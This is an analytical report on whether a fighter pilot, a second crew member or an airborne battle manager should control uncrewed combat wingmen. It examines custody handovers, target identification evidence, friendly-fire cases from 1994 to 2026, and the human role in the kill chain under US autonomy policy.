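A fighter pilot who is too busy to direct the wingmen could hand control to the crew member behind her in a two-seat fighter, or to an airborne battle manager at a console in a radar aircraft, perhaps 300 kilometres from the fight. The US Air Force is starting with the pilot alone, while Australia has done its best-known tests with a battle manager.

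No published trial compares all three in the same mission, so the entries in this table are judgements based on how the aircraft work and on the evidence discussed below.

| | Pilot of a single-seat fighter | Second crew member | Airborne battle manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare attention | Little, and least when the fight is hardest | More, though sensors and weapons already take some | Most, until one operator serves too many aircraft |
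| View of the fight | Detailed nearby, narrower farther out | The same, with more time to study it | Wide, but with less feel for one formation's problems |
| Link to the wingmen | Short, so harder to jam | Short, unless the fighter stays back | Long, so weaker on arrival |
| Exposure to attack | High | High, with two people at risk | Lower at a distance, but the aircraft is large and a prized target |
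| Training cost | Every pilot learns another job | One more person for each fighter | Fewer people, who must learn fighter tactics |
| If the aircraft is lost | A few wingmen need a new custodian | A few wingmen need a new custodian | Many wingmen need one at the same time |

### The pilot alone

The first American squadrons to direct CCA will fly the F-22, which has one seat, so they will depend entirely on the pilot. According to D'Urso, the Air Force is considering the two-seat F-15E and F-15EX, along with the single-seat F-16 and F-35A, for the role later.

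Lockheed Martin called single-seat control of drones a breakthrough when it announced its 2025 flight with an F-22. The company also says it has controlled a drone in flight with the same hardware and software architectures it built for future F-35 tests. It makes both fighters, and neither has room for a second crew member. Lockheed Martin's aircraft would be at a disadvantage if directing wingmen required one, so without workload results, the company's confidence is weak evidence that a single pilot can do the job.

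The tactical argument for giving the pilot control is speed. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center*, an analysis by a researcher at the Washington think tank and three serving officers, describes a fictional scenario in which two F-35s, each with four wingmen, hunt for enemy fighters. When the leader finds more enemy aircraft than she expected, she orders the wingmen to jam and harass them while the F-35s pull back and consult a radar aircraft or command centre. A battle manager would first have to notice the problem on his own display or hear about it from her. The scenario assumes that she has prepared tasks she can assign quickly.

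The pilot also has a better link to the wingman than a battle manager in a radar aircraft, because she is closer. The power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a wingman 300 kilometres from its controller receives about one fifty-sixth of the power it would receive from 40 kilometres, if the equipment is the same. An enemy jammer near the wingman could drown out the weaker signal much more easily. The Earth's curvature matters less, because two aircraft at 9,000 metres can be nearly 800 kilometres apart before it blocks the signal. A radar aircraft can make up some of the difference with larger antennas and more transmitting power, but that makes it easier to detect.

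If the enemy shoots down an F-22, another pilot in the formation is close enough to take over its uncrewed wingmen, but that pilot would be taking on extra work just as the formation came under attack.

### A second crew member

Some fighters already divide the work between two people. In the F-15E, a weapon systems officer sits behind the pilot and uses four screens to monitor sensors and threats and select targets. Together they can handle more demanding tasks at the same time than a pilot alone, according to Air Combat Command's *F-15E Strike Eagle*.

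Under the attention budget used earlier, a pilot could direct three wingmen, and a second crew member whose other work took up 30% of their time could direct five. This rough estimate leaves out the time the pilot and crew member spend talking to each other, for example to agree which wingman should take which target.

Boeing, which makes the F-15EX and the MQ-28, is the main commercial advocate of giving control to a second crew member. Boeing test pilot Matt Giese said in 2024 that one person could fly the F-15EX "really easily" but that teaming with drones might give the back seat a job, according to Defense One. At the Dubai air show, Boeing's Brian Hartwig argued that the large rear display suits the task, especially while autonomy is in its early days, FlightGlobal reported. A second person is most useful when the drones need frequent correction, so better mission autonomy would weaken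 the case for paying for one.

There is little flight evidence for either side. The Operator Performance Laboratory (2024) says a "battle manager" in the cockpit gave the orders in Lockheed Martin's 2024 touchscreen flights in Iowa. Defense Advancement's *Airborne Battle Management Demonstrated with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes the flights as the third test of their type and the first with a live person overseeing the AI. A person giving orders from a small aircraft's cockpit is closer to a second crew member than to a battle manager in a radar aircraft. The XQ-58A flights at Eglin offered a better comparison because they used both a single-seat F-16C and a two-seat F-15E, but public accounts don't give separate results for the two or make clear how the F-15E's crew divided the work.

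The US Air Force's F-15EX has a rear seat for a second crew member who could direct collaborative combat aircraft, but the service may leave it empty. Major Joshua Campbell, an F-15E weapon systems officer, objected to plans to do so in TWZ's *USAF Should Look At China’s Future Multi-Crew Fighter Model For F-15EX*. He proposed training experienced F-15E instructors for the new job alongside the first F-15EX pilots. In *F-15EX And Ghost Bat Team Up Over Pacific During Valiant Shield*, Newdick (2026) recalls an F-15EX pilot telling TWZ in 2024 that the back seat could hold a weapon systems officer, a cyber specialist or an air battle manager. An F-15EX and an MQ-28 flew together in Valiant Shield, but it isn't known whether they were connected. The Air Force now reportedly plans to buy 267 F-15EXs, so crewing every one for this role would require hundreds of additional specialists.

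#### What China's two-seat fighters show

Campbell's argument draws heavily on China, which has built a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter, the J-20S. According to a January 2024 article in *Ta Kung Pao*, a Chinese state-owned newspaper in Hong Kong, the back-seater in an older fighter, the J-16, was to change from a "weapon controller" to an "air mission commanding officer" who directs other aircraft and several drones. Campbell expects the J-20S's back-seater to do the same.

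Wang Danjing and Liu Ying of the Chinese air force's command college explained the reasoning behind this in a study from around 2021. They warned that a person's performance does not fall linearly as workload rises. They recommended pairing a two-seat aircraft, which would control the drones, with a single-seat one, which would stand guard and attack. This would partly solve the exposure problem by giving the crew directing the drones an escort.

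The study shows what two Chinese specialists recommended, but it doesn't show what J-20S crews can do. Campbell acknowledges that China may be overstating its abilities and that the training may be scripted. Analysts also doubted state television's footage of J-16s commanding drones. FlightGlobal reports only a belief that the J-20S's extra crew member will manage CCA. The rear seat would also be useful for training pilots or operating jammers, so its existence alone doesn't show that its occupant will manage CCA.

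### The battle manager in the E-7A

Australia's E-7A Wedgetail is a radar aircraft built from a Boeing 737 airliner. Its radar covers all directions, and its operators work at consoles and do not have to fly the aircraft. *Air Battle Managers, DAF BATTLE NETWORK, a lethal combo* (Brown, 2025) explains that air battle managers already combine information from many sources and coordinate aircraft. Directing uncrewed wingmen is therefore a smaller change of job for them than for a fighter pilot.

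In a trial announced in June 2025, a single E-7A operator took control of two MQ-28s in flight over the Woomera range in South Australia and used them in a mission against an airborne target (Australian Department of Defence, *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone*, 2025). The operator also directed a third, simulated MQ-28 (Boeing, 2025). The drones practised flying ahead of crewed aircraft to protect them. Boeing's director for the MQ-28 called the trial a first step towards building such control "natively" into the E-7A, which suggests that the team had added equipment for the test. Australian and American government laboratories helped develop the software (TWZ, *MQ-28 Ghost Bats Controlled From E-7 Wedgetail In Loyal Wingman Test*).

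Boeing finished that year's planned demonstrations by early September, four months early. According to Janes, they included combining data from several MQ-28s and sending the result to a crewed aircraft. The data sharing is useful evidence about the battle manager's view of the fight, because the operator needs one picture rather than a separate one from each drone. Neither Boeing nor the air force published how many orders the operator gave or how much other work the operator had.

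The battle manager is especially well placed to control wingmen that protect the E-7A. They stay fairly close, so the link is shorter, and the operator can see threats to the E-7A before a distant fighter pilot could. It is less certain that the same operator could direct wingmen far forward in someone else's fight. In the December 2025 missile test, an E-7A operator had custody of the MQ-28 even though a two-seat F/A-18F was flying beside it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* contrasts this with the usual idea that a CCA is controlled by the fighter or bomber it flies with. But Australia has not committed to one arrangement. Boeing has described the E-7A, F-35A and F/A-18F as possible controllers, and its 2025 plans included teaming with both fighters.

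The E-7A could also have too few operators. Australia wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025). At that ratio, eight fighters would have 24 wingmen. If each operator could direct three, as in the June trial, directing them all would occupy eight of the E-7A's ten consoles. Those operators also have other work, as one battle manager normally helps several pilots at once, according to the developer of an AI battle manager in Defence Industry Europe's *Pentagon conducts first test of AI air battle manager with U.S. pilots*.

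An enemy would have good reason to attack a radar aircraft that controlled so many wingmen. The aircraft can't turn or accelerate like a fighter, and it is hard to hide while its radar is transmitting. Keeping it farther back improves its chances of survival but lengthens its link to the wingmen. If it were shot down, the fighters would lose their wide radar picture just as their pilots had to take over the wingmen.

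#### When control should move

CSIS recommends choosing the controller by mission. It favours the pilot for fast-changing air combat and for hunting mobile ground targets. For defending a large area against aircraft and missiles, it prefers a radar aircraft or command centre that can also coordinate ships and ground-based missiles. It also prefers a command centre for planned strikes on supply routes.

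One of its examples shows why fighter pilots might object. Several F-35s are hunting enemy fighters with their CCA when an enemy squadron heads for a valuable support aircraft hundreds of miles away. A commander could send the CCA to defend the support aircraft because it matters more, but the F-35s would then continue at greater risk, without the wingmen their plan depended on.

The best controller may change during a flight. A battle manager might direct the uncrewed aircraft on the long transit, hand them to a fighter pilot near the fight, and take them back when the pilot has to defend herself or go home. This arrangement uses each person's strengths, but only if they can transfer control without confusion.

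### How custody passes from one person to another

Even a routine mission needs handovers of control. Boeing describes a launch and recovery operator overseeing an MQ-28 as it takes off, then handing it to the crew of an E-7A or a fighter. The same operator would presumably take it back for landing.

The air forces haven't published a procedure for CCA, but MAVLink, a message standard for small drones, sets out the basic exchange for transferring control. A control station requests control and specifies whether another station can later take over without permission. The drone grants the request if no station controls it or if the current one allows takeover without permission. It then repeatedly broadcasts which station is in control and rejects commands from others.

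A handover from an F-22 pilot to a battle manager could work in a similar way:

1. The battle manager requests a particular wingman, or the pilot offers it.
2. The pilot's system sends him the wingman's position, fuel, weapons, current task and next planned move. It also sends any limits on the task and any weapon authorizations in force.
3. The battle manager checks that he has a working link to the wingman and accepts custody. Until then the pilot keeps it.
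4. The wingman records him as its custodian and stops accepting the pilot's orders.
5. The wingman reports the change to both of them, and the battle manager confirms over the radio or data link that he has it.

If each message has a 5% chance of being lost, a request, an acceptance and a confirmation all arrive on the first attempt only 86% of the time. Repeating them helps, but no number of messages over an unreliable link can make both people certain they agree, because the last one could always be lost. Letting the wingman's own record decide who has custody at least prevents it from obeying two people at once. The pilot may still believe she has custody when she doesn't, so her display should mark its information as old if the wingman stops reporting.

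Rules for approving transfers of control also involve a compromise. If the current controller must approve every transfer, nobody can take over after the enemy destroys her aircraft. But a battle manager who doesn't need her approval could take a wingman away while she is relying on it for cover. A sensible rule would require her permission while her link works, and name in advance who may take over once it has been down for a set time.

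#### Orders and authorizations still in force

Control of an uncrewed wingman can pass successfully to someone who misunderstands what it is about to do. Suppose the pilot has told the wingman to patrol a block of airspace and authorized it to fire until 14:30 at tracks there that meet certain conditions. She hands it over to the battle manager at 14:10, and it fires at 14:12. She is no longer watching it, and the battle manager may never have read the conditions.

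The safer default is to cancel unused authorizations at the handover and make the battle manager issue them again. He then has to check the conditions against his own picture, which may include a friendly aircraft that the pilot didn't know about. If this takes him 15 seconds, an enemy flying head-on toward the wingman gets about 8 kilometres closer, so the pilot and battle manager might do better to postpone the handover until after an engagement.

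Cancelling the authorization to fire won't bring back a missile already in flight, so whoever takes control of the wingman has to know that the missile is there, what its target is and which aircraft is sending it corrections. Otherwise they might order the wingman to turn away and interrupt the tracking the missile depends on.

A pilot who gives up control of a wingman still has to remember that she can't count on it to cover her or carry missiles for her. She also needs to know where it will fly so she can stay clear of it.

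*Landmark Exchange of UAS Control Between Airborne Crews* (Simpson, 2023) describes a British demonstration in which crews in two helicopters passed control of an uncrewed aircraft between them in flight. The crews came from a Royal Navy squadron and had only a short training programme from QinetiQ, the company that ran the project. The basic skill therefore seems learnable, although the crews did not have to use it under fire.

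### Borrowing another service's wingmen

American planners want handovers to work between services too. In 2023 Rear Admiral Andrew Loiselle, then the US Navy's director of air warfare, said the Navy and Air Force were close to signing an agreement to control each other's CCA. TWZ's *Navy Carrier-Based Drones Will Be Able To Be Controlled* suggested that an Air Force B-21 bomber far from its base could pick up wingmen launched from an aircraft carrier, take them into defended airspace and return them to the Navy on the way out. An aircraft, ship or ground station from either service could also take over if the enemy destroyed one control station.

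That September, the two services agreed to standardise the aircraft architecture, communications links, autonomy architecture and ground control, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Navy collaborating on 4 ‘fundamentals’ of CCA drones* (2023). The Navy wants the services' different aircraft to be "interchangeable", as Rear Admiral Michael Donnelly put it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Navy Eyes ‘Interchangeable’ CCAs with Air Force, Lessons from MQ-25*. The Marine Corps has since joined the effort, according to Trevithick.

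The government-owned UCI messages reached version 2.5 in January 2026, according to Open Arsenal's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026). NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation development command, reported major progress with the A-GRA interfaces in its test of autonomous BQM-177A target jets. Both steps make it more likely that a Navy control station can send orders that an Air Force wingman can process.

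Crews will need common habits as well as common messages. If Air Force pilots expect authorizations to end at a handover but Navy pilots expect them to continue, a wingman could fire after a technically perfect transfer when the receiving crew thought it couldn't. Crews from different countries may also have different legal limits on when they can fire. The receiving crew should therefore see the conditions of an authorization, since a label such as "weapons free" could mislead them.

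### Flying, tasking and permission to fire

Handovers are easier to understand if "control" is divided into three powers. One person can be responsible for the aircraft's safe flight, a second can give it tactical tasks, and a third can permit it to fire.

NATO's STANAG 4586, a standard ratified in 2002, divides control of drones into five levels, according to Defense Update's *STANAG 4586*. At the first level, a station can only receive the drone's data through someone else, and at the second it can receive the data directly. The third allows it to control the drone's payload, such as a camera. The fourth adds control of the flight, and the fifth adds launch and landing. One soldier can therefore point the camera while another flies the drone. The scale has no separate level for permission to fire, so it can't by itself settle who may authorize a CCA's shot.

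Responsibility for safe flight is the easiest part of control to give to someone far from the fight, because onboard software makes the rapid corrections. NAVAIR reports that in one US Navy test, operators in Maryland used a network of low-orbit satellites to control an MQ-20 flying from a site in California. A distant operator could watch for engine trouble and plan the trip home while the F-22 pilot thought about tactics. The operator would still need to tell the pilot before bringing a damaged wingman back, or she would lose its missiles without warning.

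Tactical tasking requires an up-to-date view of the fight and a link that works when plans change. Permission to fire also requires a reliable identification and knowledge of the rules that apply. A battle manager may be better placed to give that permission than to choose the wingman's next turn. He may know, for example, that a friendly aircraft with a broken radio is on its way home.

Australia's December 2025 test divided the work in roughly this way. According to Boeing (2025), the F/A-18F flew with the MQ-28 and identified and tracked the target, the MQ-28 adjusted its own position, and the E-7A operator gave permission to fire. The operator also had custody of the MQ-28, which Boeing linked to safety and oversight of the engagement. The fighter's crew could concentrate on the target without supervising the drone.

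But the E-7A operator who authorized the shot was relying on an identification from the F/A-18F. If it had been wrong, the operator could have said that the target arrived already identified, and the F/A-18F crew that they hadn't authorized the shot. Each might check less carefully, relying on the other to catch a mistake. This hardly mattered in a planned test on a closed range with a known target. In combat, both need to know whether the operator is expected to check the identification or only to confirm that the rules allow a shot.

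The split can also produce conflicting orders. The battle manager might authorize a shot just as the pilot tells the wingman to turn away from a threat. Asking the battle manager for permission to shoot also takes time. A workable arrangement would allow only one person at a time to authorize a shot but let either the pilot or the battle manager stop it before launch. This rule favours holding fire, which in some fights will mean losing a wingman or letting an enemy escape.

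Interface designers can accidentally undo this separation. In the Boeing video that FlightGlobal describes, an F-15EX crew member uses menus to give MQ-28s their tasks and their rules of engagement, which define when force is allowed. Those drones were unarmed and only scouting. On an armed drone, a menu item that combined "patrol here" with permission to engage would let the crew member authorize a shot while thinking only about where to send the aircraft.

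## Identifying the target before a wingman shoots

In the patrol example, the unknown track is 80 kilometres from the F-22 and approaching it fast. The pilot or a battle manager has to identify the track from indirect evidence, and each kind can mislead in a different way.

### What a pilot can learn about a distant aircraft

The quickest check is electronic. An identification friend or foe (IFF) system transmits a coded signal, and a transponder on the other aircraft sends back a coded reply. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes the four modes on F-15s of the 1990s. Mode I was a general signal with 32 possible codes. Mode II had 4,096 codes and identified individual aircraft. Mode III was shared by military and civilian aircraft and was not secure. Mode IV was encrypted and worked only if both aircraft carried compatible codes. American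 forces have since moved to Mode 5, which is also encrypted.

A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy would need the right key to produce one. Silence does not prove that an aircraft is hostile, since an airliner has no military key and a friendly fighter may have a broken transponder, an expired key, or an antenna blocked by its own wing in a turn. Crews can make mistakes even with working equipment. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a manual for several American services, followed an order from a senior Pentagon council to strengthen Mode 4 procedures.

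Software might match a friendly aircraft's genuine reply to the track of an enemy flying close beside it, because an interrogation beam 3 degrees wide is about 4 kilometres across at a distance of 80 kilometres.

Radar can sometimes reveal an aircraft's type. Spinning engine blades make the reflected signal flicker at a rate that software can compare with known engines. For example, 30 blades turning 150 times a second produce a flicker at 4,500 hertz. This works only when the radar can see into the engine, and stealth designs hide the blades. Radar can also measure how reflections are spread along the aircraft's length. It can separate features *c*/2*B* apart, where *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the range of frequencies it transmits. A range of 500 megahertz separates features 30 centimetres apart, enough to divide a 15-metre fighter into about 50 slices. But this profile changes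 with viewing angle, and the software may have no good example from the radar's angle.

An infrared camera can show an aircraft's shape, but only at fairly short range. If each pixel covers a ten-thousandth of a radian, a fighter with a 10-metre wingspan is two or three pixels wide at 40 kilometres and 10 pixels wide at 10 kilometres. Cloud can hide it completely.

Other receivers detect the target's own radar and compare its frequency and pulses with a library of known radars. An enemy can defeat this by keeping the radar off. None of these methods shows which side is flying the aircraft, which matters when both sides use the same type, as Russia and Ukraine do with the Su-27.

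Knowing where a target came from can help identify it. If a radar aircraft has tracked the target continuously since it took off from an enemy base, the target is very probably hostile. A gap in the track makes this less certain, because the software may have picked up a different aircraft afterwards. Behaviour is less reliable than origin because, although airliners usually keep to predictable routes and heights, a damaged friendly fighter might fly home fast, off its planned route and without a working radio.

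Friendly aircraft also report their positions and identities over data links such as Link 16, the main network that American and allied forces share. This lets a pilot rule out many tracks as targets at once, but an aircraft missing from the network may be a friendly one that has lost its connection. Finally, a pilot can fly close enough to identify an aircraft by sight, but this gives up the advantage of a long-range missile, and the pilot can still misidentify it.

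### How evidence becomes permission

Rules of engagement determine what a pilot may do with this evidence. Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* describes their political, military and legal purposes. They are especially important when a pilot can't ask anyone. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for American military lawyers, explains that they give commanders national policy to follow when they may be unable to reach higher authority. The rules can also forbid certain targets or weapons for political reasons.

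The American standing rules let troops use force in self-defence against a hostile act or evident hostile intent, as long as the force is necessary and in proportion to the threat. Once the appropriate authority has declared an enemy force hostile, American units may attack its members without waiting for a threatening act, so a pilot can fire at an enemy fighter whose pilot hasn't noticed her.

Such a declaration makes identification more important. It permits an attack on the enemy's aircraft, but the pilot still has to confirm that a track is one of them.

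Self-defence raises a problem for uncrewed wingmen because nobody aboard is in danger if an unknown aircraft fires at one. Eflein notes that peacetime rules also give guidance on defending property, so commanders would need to specify when a pilot may shoot to save a wingman.

The exact evidence that American pilots need before a long-range shot is generally secret. Public doctrine distinguishes positive identification, based on evidence such as a coded reply or a sighting, from procedural identification, based on where, when and how an aircraft is flying. A rule might require no encrypted reply, a radar match to an enemy type, and a continuous track from an enemy base. The radar match would help to exclude airliners, which also send no encrypted reply, and the track would help to exclude a friendly country's jets of the same type.

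### What one hostile report is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a source labels 95% of hostile aircraft as hostile, but also gives that label to 5% of all other aircraft. How far to trust the label depends on what else is flying.

If 80 of the 100 aircraft in an area are hostile, the source labels 76 of them as hostile and mislabels one of the other 20 as hostile, so a hostile label is right 98.7% of the time. If only 20 are hostile, the source labels 19 of them as hostile and mislabels four of the other 80. The label is then right only 82.6% of the time, and slightly more than one shot in six would be at the wrong aircraft.

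The same calculation is easier with odds. A hostile report multiplies the odds that the aircraft is hostile by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If 20% of aircraft are hostile, the odds start at 0.25, rise to 4.75 after one hostile report, and reach 90.25, or 98.9% confidence, after a second, independent report of equal accuracy. If the second report only repeats the same sensor's error, the odds stay at 4.75, or 82.6% confidence.

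Many pairs of sources fall between these extremes. The middle column below is for a second source that also mislabels half of the harmless aircraft the first one mislabeled.

| Share of aircraft that are hostile | One hostile report | Two reports with partly shared errors | Two independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 82.6% | 90.0% | 98.9% |
| 2% | 27.9% | 42.4% | 88.0% |

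Requiring two reports also leaves more hostile aircraft unconfirmed. Each source misses 5% of them, so two independent sources would both recognise only about 90%. The pilot would have to hold fire against the remaining 10% or find other evidence, while those aircraft might be free to shoot at her.

The same calculation applies to transponder silence. Suppose that 20% of aircraft are hostile and never answer, and the rest are friendly and answer 95% of the time. Silence then multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 20, which raises the probability from 20% to 83%. If a fault means that only half of the friendly aircraft appear to answer, silence only doubles the odds, and the probability is 33%. A pilot who doesn't know about the fault would still believe it was 83%.

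### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. A coalition had barred Iraqi aircraft from the area, and the F-15s were searching it before other aircraft arrived. An Air Force accident board investigated, and GAO later reviewed the investigation.

The pilots had reason to think no friendly aircraft were there. Nobody else was supposed to enter until fighters had searched the zone, and the day's flight schedule listed the helicopters "as required", without times. The crew of an AWACS, an American radar aircraft flying over Turkey, knew the Black Hawks had entered. The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown contacts to the AWACS, but nobody aboard told them about the helicopters. Eflein notes that this crew had arrived three days earlier and was on its first mission in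 the region. The helicopter crews couldn't hear the conversation because they were on a different radio frequency.

Investigators never fully established why the electronic checks failed. The Black Hawks were using the Mode I code for flights outside the zone, and the board's president blamed this for the missing reply. GAO concluded that this explanation was wrong. With some of the settings the lead pilot described, his F-15 should have displayed any Mode I or II reply, whatever its code. On the day of the shootdown, he said he had initially received a positive Mode IV reply. Nine days later, he testified that it had lasted only a second and called it an anomaly.

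Meanwhile, the AWACS was receiving friendly replies from the helicopters. They began intermittently about seven minutes before the shootdown, became more frequent, and then continued without a break for two minutes. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters appeared too close together on the consoles for the crew to tell them apart.

Each F-15 pilot then made a single pass to look at the helicopters. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds, and the other pilot, who was farther away, for two or three. The board found that the pilots were unlikely to have seen any markings at the speeds, heights and distances they flew. The lead pilot saw no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour. He took the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-designed attack helicopter, because they were in the middle of Iraq. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks on small wings, in a similar position to the weapons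 on a Hind.

The lead pilot asked his human wingman to confirm the identification. The wingman replied "Tally two", and later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters. The board thought the lead pilot could reasonably have understood the reply as agreement, but another investigator concluded that he had probably announced the attack before he heard it.

The lead pilot therefore seemed to have four kinds of evidence that the helicopters were hostile: their silence, their location, their appearance and his colleague's agreement. But their location counted against them only because he wrongly believed that no friendly helicopters were there, and that belief probably affected what he saw in those few seconds. His colleague had not identified the helicopters. In the earlier calculation, if someone starts by putting the odds of a friendly aircraft at zero, no evidence can raise them,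 because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

The pilots also had time to check further. The mission director told GAO that the pilots could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the zone. Standing orders required the pilots to report such an intercept to a senior officer aboard the AWACS, who had the authority to stop it, but they did not contact him. Although he knew about the intercept, he testified that he had no idea they would act so quickly.

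The Air Force maintained that the pilots had followed the rules of engagement. Eflein argues that, if so, the rules may have been seriously deficient. The next day, commanders began to tighten the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters, put Black Hawk flight times in the schedule, give the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters, and paint white stripes on their rotor blades. They also required spoken confirmation that each aircraft's Mode IV worked before it entered the zone. If an aircraft later failed to respond, a faulty transponder was then a less likely explanation.

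### Friendly fire from 2024 to 2026

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy F/A-18F fighters returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One crew ejected before a missile hit their jet, and another missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. People aboard the cruiser had mistaken the destroyed jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi forces, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation.

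As in 1994, a mistaken belief about which aircraft were present influenced the decision. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, and that the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". When jets are returning to a carrier, many of the aircraft nearby are friendly, so a hostile report deserves less trust there than one over enemy territory.

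The ship's equipment made the mistake harder to catch. Its IFF system failed intermittently, sometimes showing old replies or no Mode 5 replies, and the people on watch didn't know it wasn't working. Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had radar problems. Too many of these sources had faults at once for the crew to use one to correct another. Navy officials later found the IFF software problem on other types of ship.

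The investigators still found the decision wrong given all the information available to the ship's captain. People on watch across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent it, according to an investigation passage quoted by Task & Purpose. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cited too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues did not challenge the error firmly enough. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. For almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to stop.

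In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes later reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles. Public findings are limited, but Iran has no F-15s, so reliably identifying the aircraft type would probably have prevented the shots.

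On 4 December, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. The preliminary finding is that "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" caused the ejection, but it is unclear whether anything hit the jet (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). CENTCOM has not explained how the other aircraft's crew came to target it.

### When the evidence comes through a wingman

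A pilot with wingmen may know less about the evidence for a target's identity than the F-15 pilots did in 1994, because those pilots at least knew which checks they had made. The F-22 pilot may see only a red symbol, which could mean that two different sensors matched the target to an enemy type or that somebody on a radar aircraft marked it hostile 20 minutes ago.

When a label's origin is hidden, it is also easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a wingman's radar mislabels a track and sends the label to both the F-22 and an E-7A, which passes it to the F-22 as part of its own picture. If software treats these as independent reports, it will calculate 98.9% confidence in the earlier example when the correct figure is 82.6%. A second opinion from the battle manager won't help if he is looking at the same label.

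Two wingmen with the same radar and identification software may not identify a target independently, because an unusual viewing angle or a missing entry in the software's library could mislead both. They would agree more often than two different types of sensor, but their agreement would be weaker evidence of the target's identity.

Using a track from a third aircraft can also introduce alignment errors. If that aircraft's measured direction is off by half a degree, a target 100 kilometres from it will appear nearly 900 metres out of place. Software could then attach the target's identification to a neighbouring aircraft, even though no sensor misidentified anything.

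Wingmen can also gather better evidence of what the target is. One could look at it from another angle, interrogate its transponder again, or fly close enough to take an infrared picture. The pilot could then study the stored picture for longer than the few seconds the F-15 pilots had. In the patrol example, however, the wingman starts 40 kilometres from the unknown aircraft and would need about 57 seconds to get within 10 kilometres, most of the time the pilot has. The wingman would also be much easier to shoot at by then.

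To check a hostile label, the pilot needs the display to show:

- which kinds of evidence support the label, which are missing, and which point the other way;
- which aircraft and sensor supplied each piece of evidence, with repeated reports grouped together;
- when a sensor last measured the target, and whether its current position is only a prediction;
- which IFF modes the interrogating aircraft tried, what came back, and whether the equipment was working;
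- who or what assigned the label, when, and whether it has changed;
- any gap in the track, or another aircraft close enough for software to have confused the two;
- friendly and neutral aircraft expected in the area that nobody has located.

The last item would have helped in both 1994 and 2024, because the people who fired did not realise that friendly aircraft were still unaccounted for. It depends on accurate flight schedules, so a better cockpit display alone can't provide it.

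The pilot can't read all of this for every track in the minute she may have. The display could put a short line beside the label, such as "radar type match, one source, 4 seconds old, no IFF reply", and show the rest when she touches it. It should interrupt her only when something undermines the label, such as a friendly reply from nearby or an IFF fault on the aircraft that sent the query. Even a good summary could lead her to rely too much on the software, but she could at least see when a high-confidence label came from a single radar.

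## The steps from a pilot's order to a missile launch

Once the F-22 pilot accepts that the approaching track is hostile, a person or software still has to choose which aircraft will shoot, authorize the shot and bring that aircraft within range. Military writers call the sequence from finding a target to attacking it the kill chain. Software can now perform most of it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on which parts a person must still perform.

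### Ten steps and who may take them

Under the directive, a weapon is "semi-autonomous" if it is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Software in such a weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, and time the shot. A pilot and a wingman could share the work like this:

| Step | What software may do | What the person does |
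|---|---|---|
| Find | Search with the wingman's sensors and report new objects | Choose where to search |
| Track | Combine sensor reports and predict the object's path | Notice when a track is old or doubtful |
| Identify | Compare the evidence and suggest a label | Accept, question or change the label |
| Choose a target | Draw attention to possible targets | Select the aircraft, or the particular group, to attack |
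| Choose a shooter | Compare each aircraft's range, fuel and missiles | Pick a wingman or accept the software's choice |
| Authorize | Check that the order is complete | Decide that the wingman may fire |
| Reach a firing position | Plan and fly the approach | Change or stop the approach |
| Launch | Load the target data, pick the moment and release the missile | Cancel before release |
| Guide | Keep tracking the target and send corrections | Stop the corrections |
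| Break off | Turn away when the missile no longer needs help | Order the wingman out early |

The directive requires only that a person choose the target. The US Air Force's policy for CCA also requires a person to make the decision to release a weapon. Software may time the shot, so a pilot can authorize a wingman to fire without knowing when the missile will launch.

The steps don't have to happen in this order. Suppose the pilot authorizes a shot when the wingman is 80 kilometres from its target, and the wingman fires at 40 kilometres. At the speeds used earlier, the launch comes about 75 seconds after her decision. If the missile averages 900 metres per second, it meets the approaching target about 34 seconds later. If the missile's own radar takes over guidance 15 kilometres from the target, corrections affect only the first 21 seconds of its flight.

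If the pilot decides early, she has 75 seconds to cancel the launch, then another 21 in which stopping the corrections to the missile's course might make it miss. But her evidence also gets older. In 75 seconds a friendly fighter can fly 20 kilometres, far enough to bring it close to the target. If she waits until the wingman is ready to fire, she has more recent evidence but may have to decide in the middle of another task.

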